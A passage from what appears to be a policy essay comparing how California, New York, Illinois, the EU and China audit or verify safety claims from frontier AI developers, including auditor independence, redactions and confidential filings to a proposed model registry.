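New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and also requires no audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. M was trained with about 3.4 × 10^24, roughly a thirtieth of that, so none of these laws would cover it.

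Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify it, but that power does not oblige them to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state might enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, but consider the law a critical first step.

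*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The case for starting there is persuasive, since a published framework gives employees and reporters something to compare with the developer's conduct, and an auditor would need it anyway. But the argument does little to justify requiring only transparency, because outsiders who read the framework cannot see whether the staff follow it.

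SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made audits compulsory in California, according to Lawfare. In September 2026 he signed two narrower laws that regulate independent auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. An early draft would have given developers a reason to seek certification, by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the final law has no such provision. BSA, a software trade group that opposed the bill, welcomed amendments in August that made clear no developer had to hire a verifier.

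The companion law, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, where people can also report misconduct. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that this is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who only reran M's benchmark would probably not have to register.

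AB 1405 forbids auditors to take on work if a financial or personal tie would likely impair their independence. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. An auditor could therefore be lenient in the hope of a job offer soon after the audit ends.

#### Illinois

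Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Every year from 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor's report must explain any failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary. A developer that fails to commission the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Levi and colleagues.

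On the four tests, this is close to Gujarat's old system, because the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and makes the redactions. But the law requires the auditor to be independent and to have all the necessary materials, so access is better than in most voluntary audits. Illinois already allows the agency that administers the law to charge large developers fees to cover its costs. Legislators could extend this by having the agency choose the auditors and pay them from the fees.

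The audit's scope is also limited. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as covering compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, while Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations more generally. On either reading, the auditor checks whether the developer did what the law requires. A developer could follow a weak framework, get a clean report and still be wrong about its model's risk.

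#### The EU

The EU's AI Office can do much more than a hired auditor, but it usually decides for itself whether to act. Articles 75a to 75d, which the EU added to the AI Act in July, allow its inspectors to question staff, record their answers and seal premises or records. The office can order a company to keep documents and appoint independent experts and auditors. It may use these powers before it opens a formal investigation. If a company refuses a formally ordered inspection, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

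These articles cover only certain AI systems, mainly those built by the maker of the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Article 92 of the Act separately allows the Commission to evaluate a model such as M itself, through an API or with access to source code, and to appoint independent experts for the evaluation.

National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate a suspected breach involving an AI system the office supervises. The office must reply within four months but can decline if it gives reasons. A false entry could therefore stay in the database unless somebody becomes suspicious and persuades the office to investigate.

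Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale. For those that the AI Office supervises, the Commission has a notified body do the assessment on its behalf, and can withdraw the work at once if the body does it badly. As in the Gujarat reform, the company does not control who is appointed, but here it still pays the assessor directly.

#### China

China's system is the only one of the five in which officials routinely test a model before its developer can launch it. Rules from 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from 2024 sets numerical targets for the developer's own assessment. People must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of the items must be acceptable. They must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90%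 of its answers must pass.

Officials then test the models themselves. The Financial Times's *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) reported that local offices of the internet regulator put large batches of questions to each model, many about politically sensitive subjects, and reviewed its training data. An employee of one company said the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation and that the process took months.

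This shows that a government can test models on a large scale before registration. But the tests mainly concern what a model is willing to say, so passing them would not show that M scores 73% or poses little risk of aiding cyberattacks. The officials don't depend on the developer, but their government has a strong interest in the political results. The government publishes lists of approved services but not the detailed test results, so outsiders cannot check the officials' work.

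### Confidential filings

Confidential filings protect trade secrets and withhold information that could aid misuse, and McKernon and colleagues give further reasons to keep a registry private at first. Saboteurs or thieves could use the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to a model. Published technical details might also encourage developers to race each other and neglect safety. They add that a private registry would be quicker to set up, partly because it would face less public scrutiny. But secrecy also excludes outside readers, who have caught errors that officials missed or never looked for.

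In Illinois, redactions can weaken even a compulsory audit. Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. But they send the state the same redacted version, and DLA Piper notes that no provision gives officials an explicit right to the full report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators may be able to obtain it later. Until then, officials who have only the redacted version cannot tell whether the redactions hide a failed test.

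The method of testing can be secret too. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly close to completing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release. Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear how the reviews would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether participation was truly voluntary. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September. Keeping the exact questions secret makes sense, but there is less reason to hide which risks the testers examine, how much access they get and what counts as a pass. Without that information, a buyer would learn very little from a registry entry that read "tested by the US government".

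Sharing filings among governments is a compromise between secrecy and publication. Narayan proposes that New York could share its confidential AI safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, without a new law. He is particularly concerned about models that developers use internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Officials in other states would otherwise have little chance to learn about these models.

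Letting more officials read the filings would help most if they compared them. If a developer described an incident as minor in New York and serious in California, someone with both reports could ask why. But officials can't verify a report, however many of them read it, unless at least one can test its claims. Each additional reader also makes a leak slightly more likely.

A registry can avoid some of this trade-off by deciding separately who may see each item in an entry. M's score and test settings could be public, since they reveal little that a competitor or criminal could use. The names of the newspaper publishers that licensed their articles could go to officials and an auditor, who could then contact the publishers. Access to the detailed results of the hacking tasks might need to be limited to a few specialists. For each hidden item, the public entry could state who examined it,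 when, and whether they saw the original evidence or only the developer's summary.
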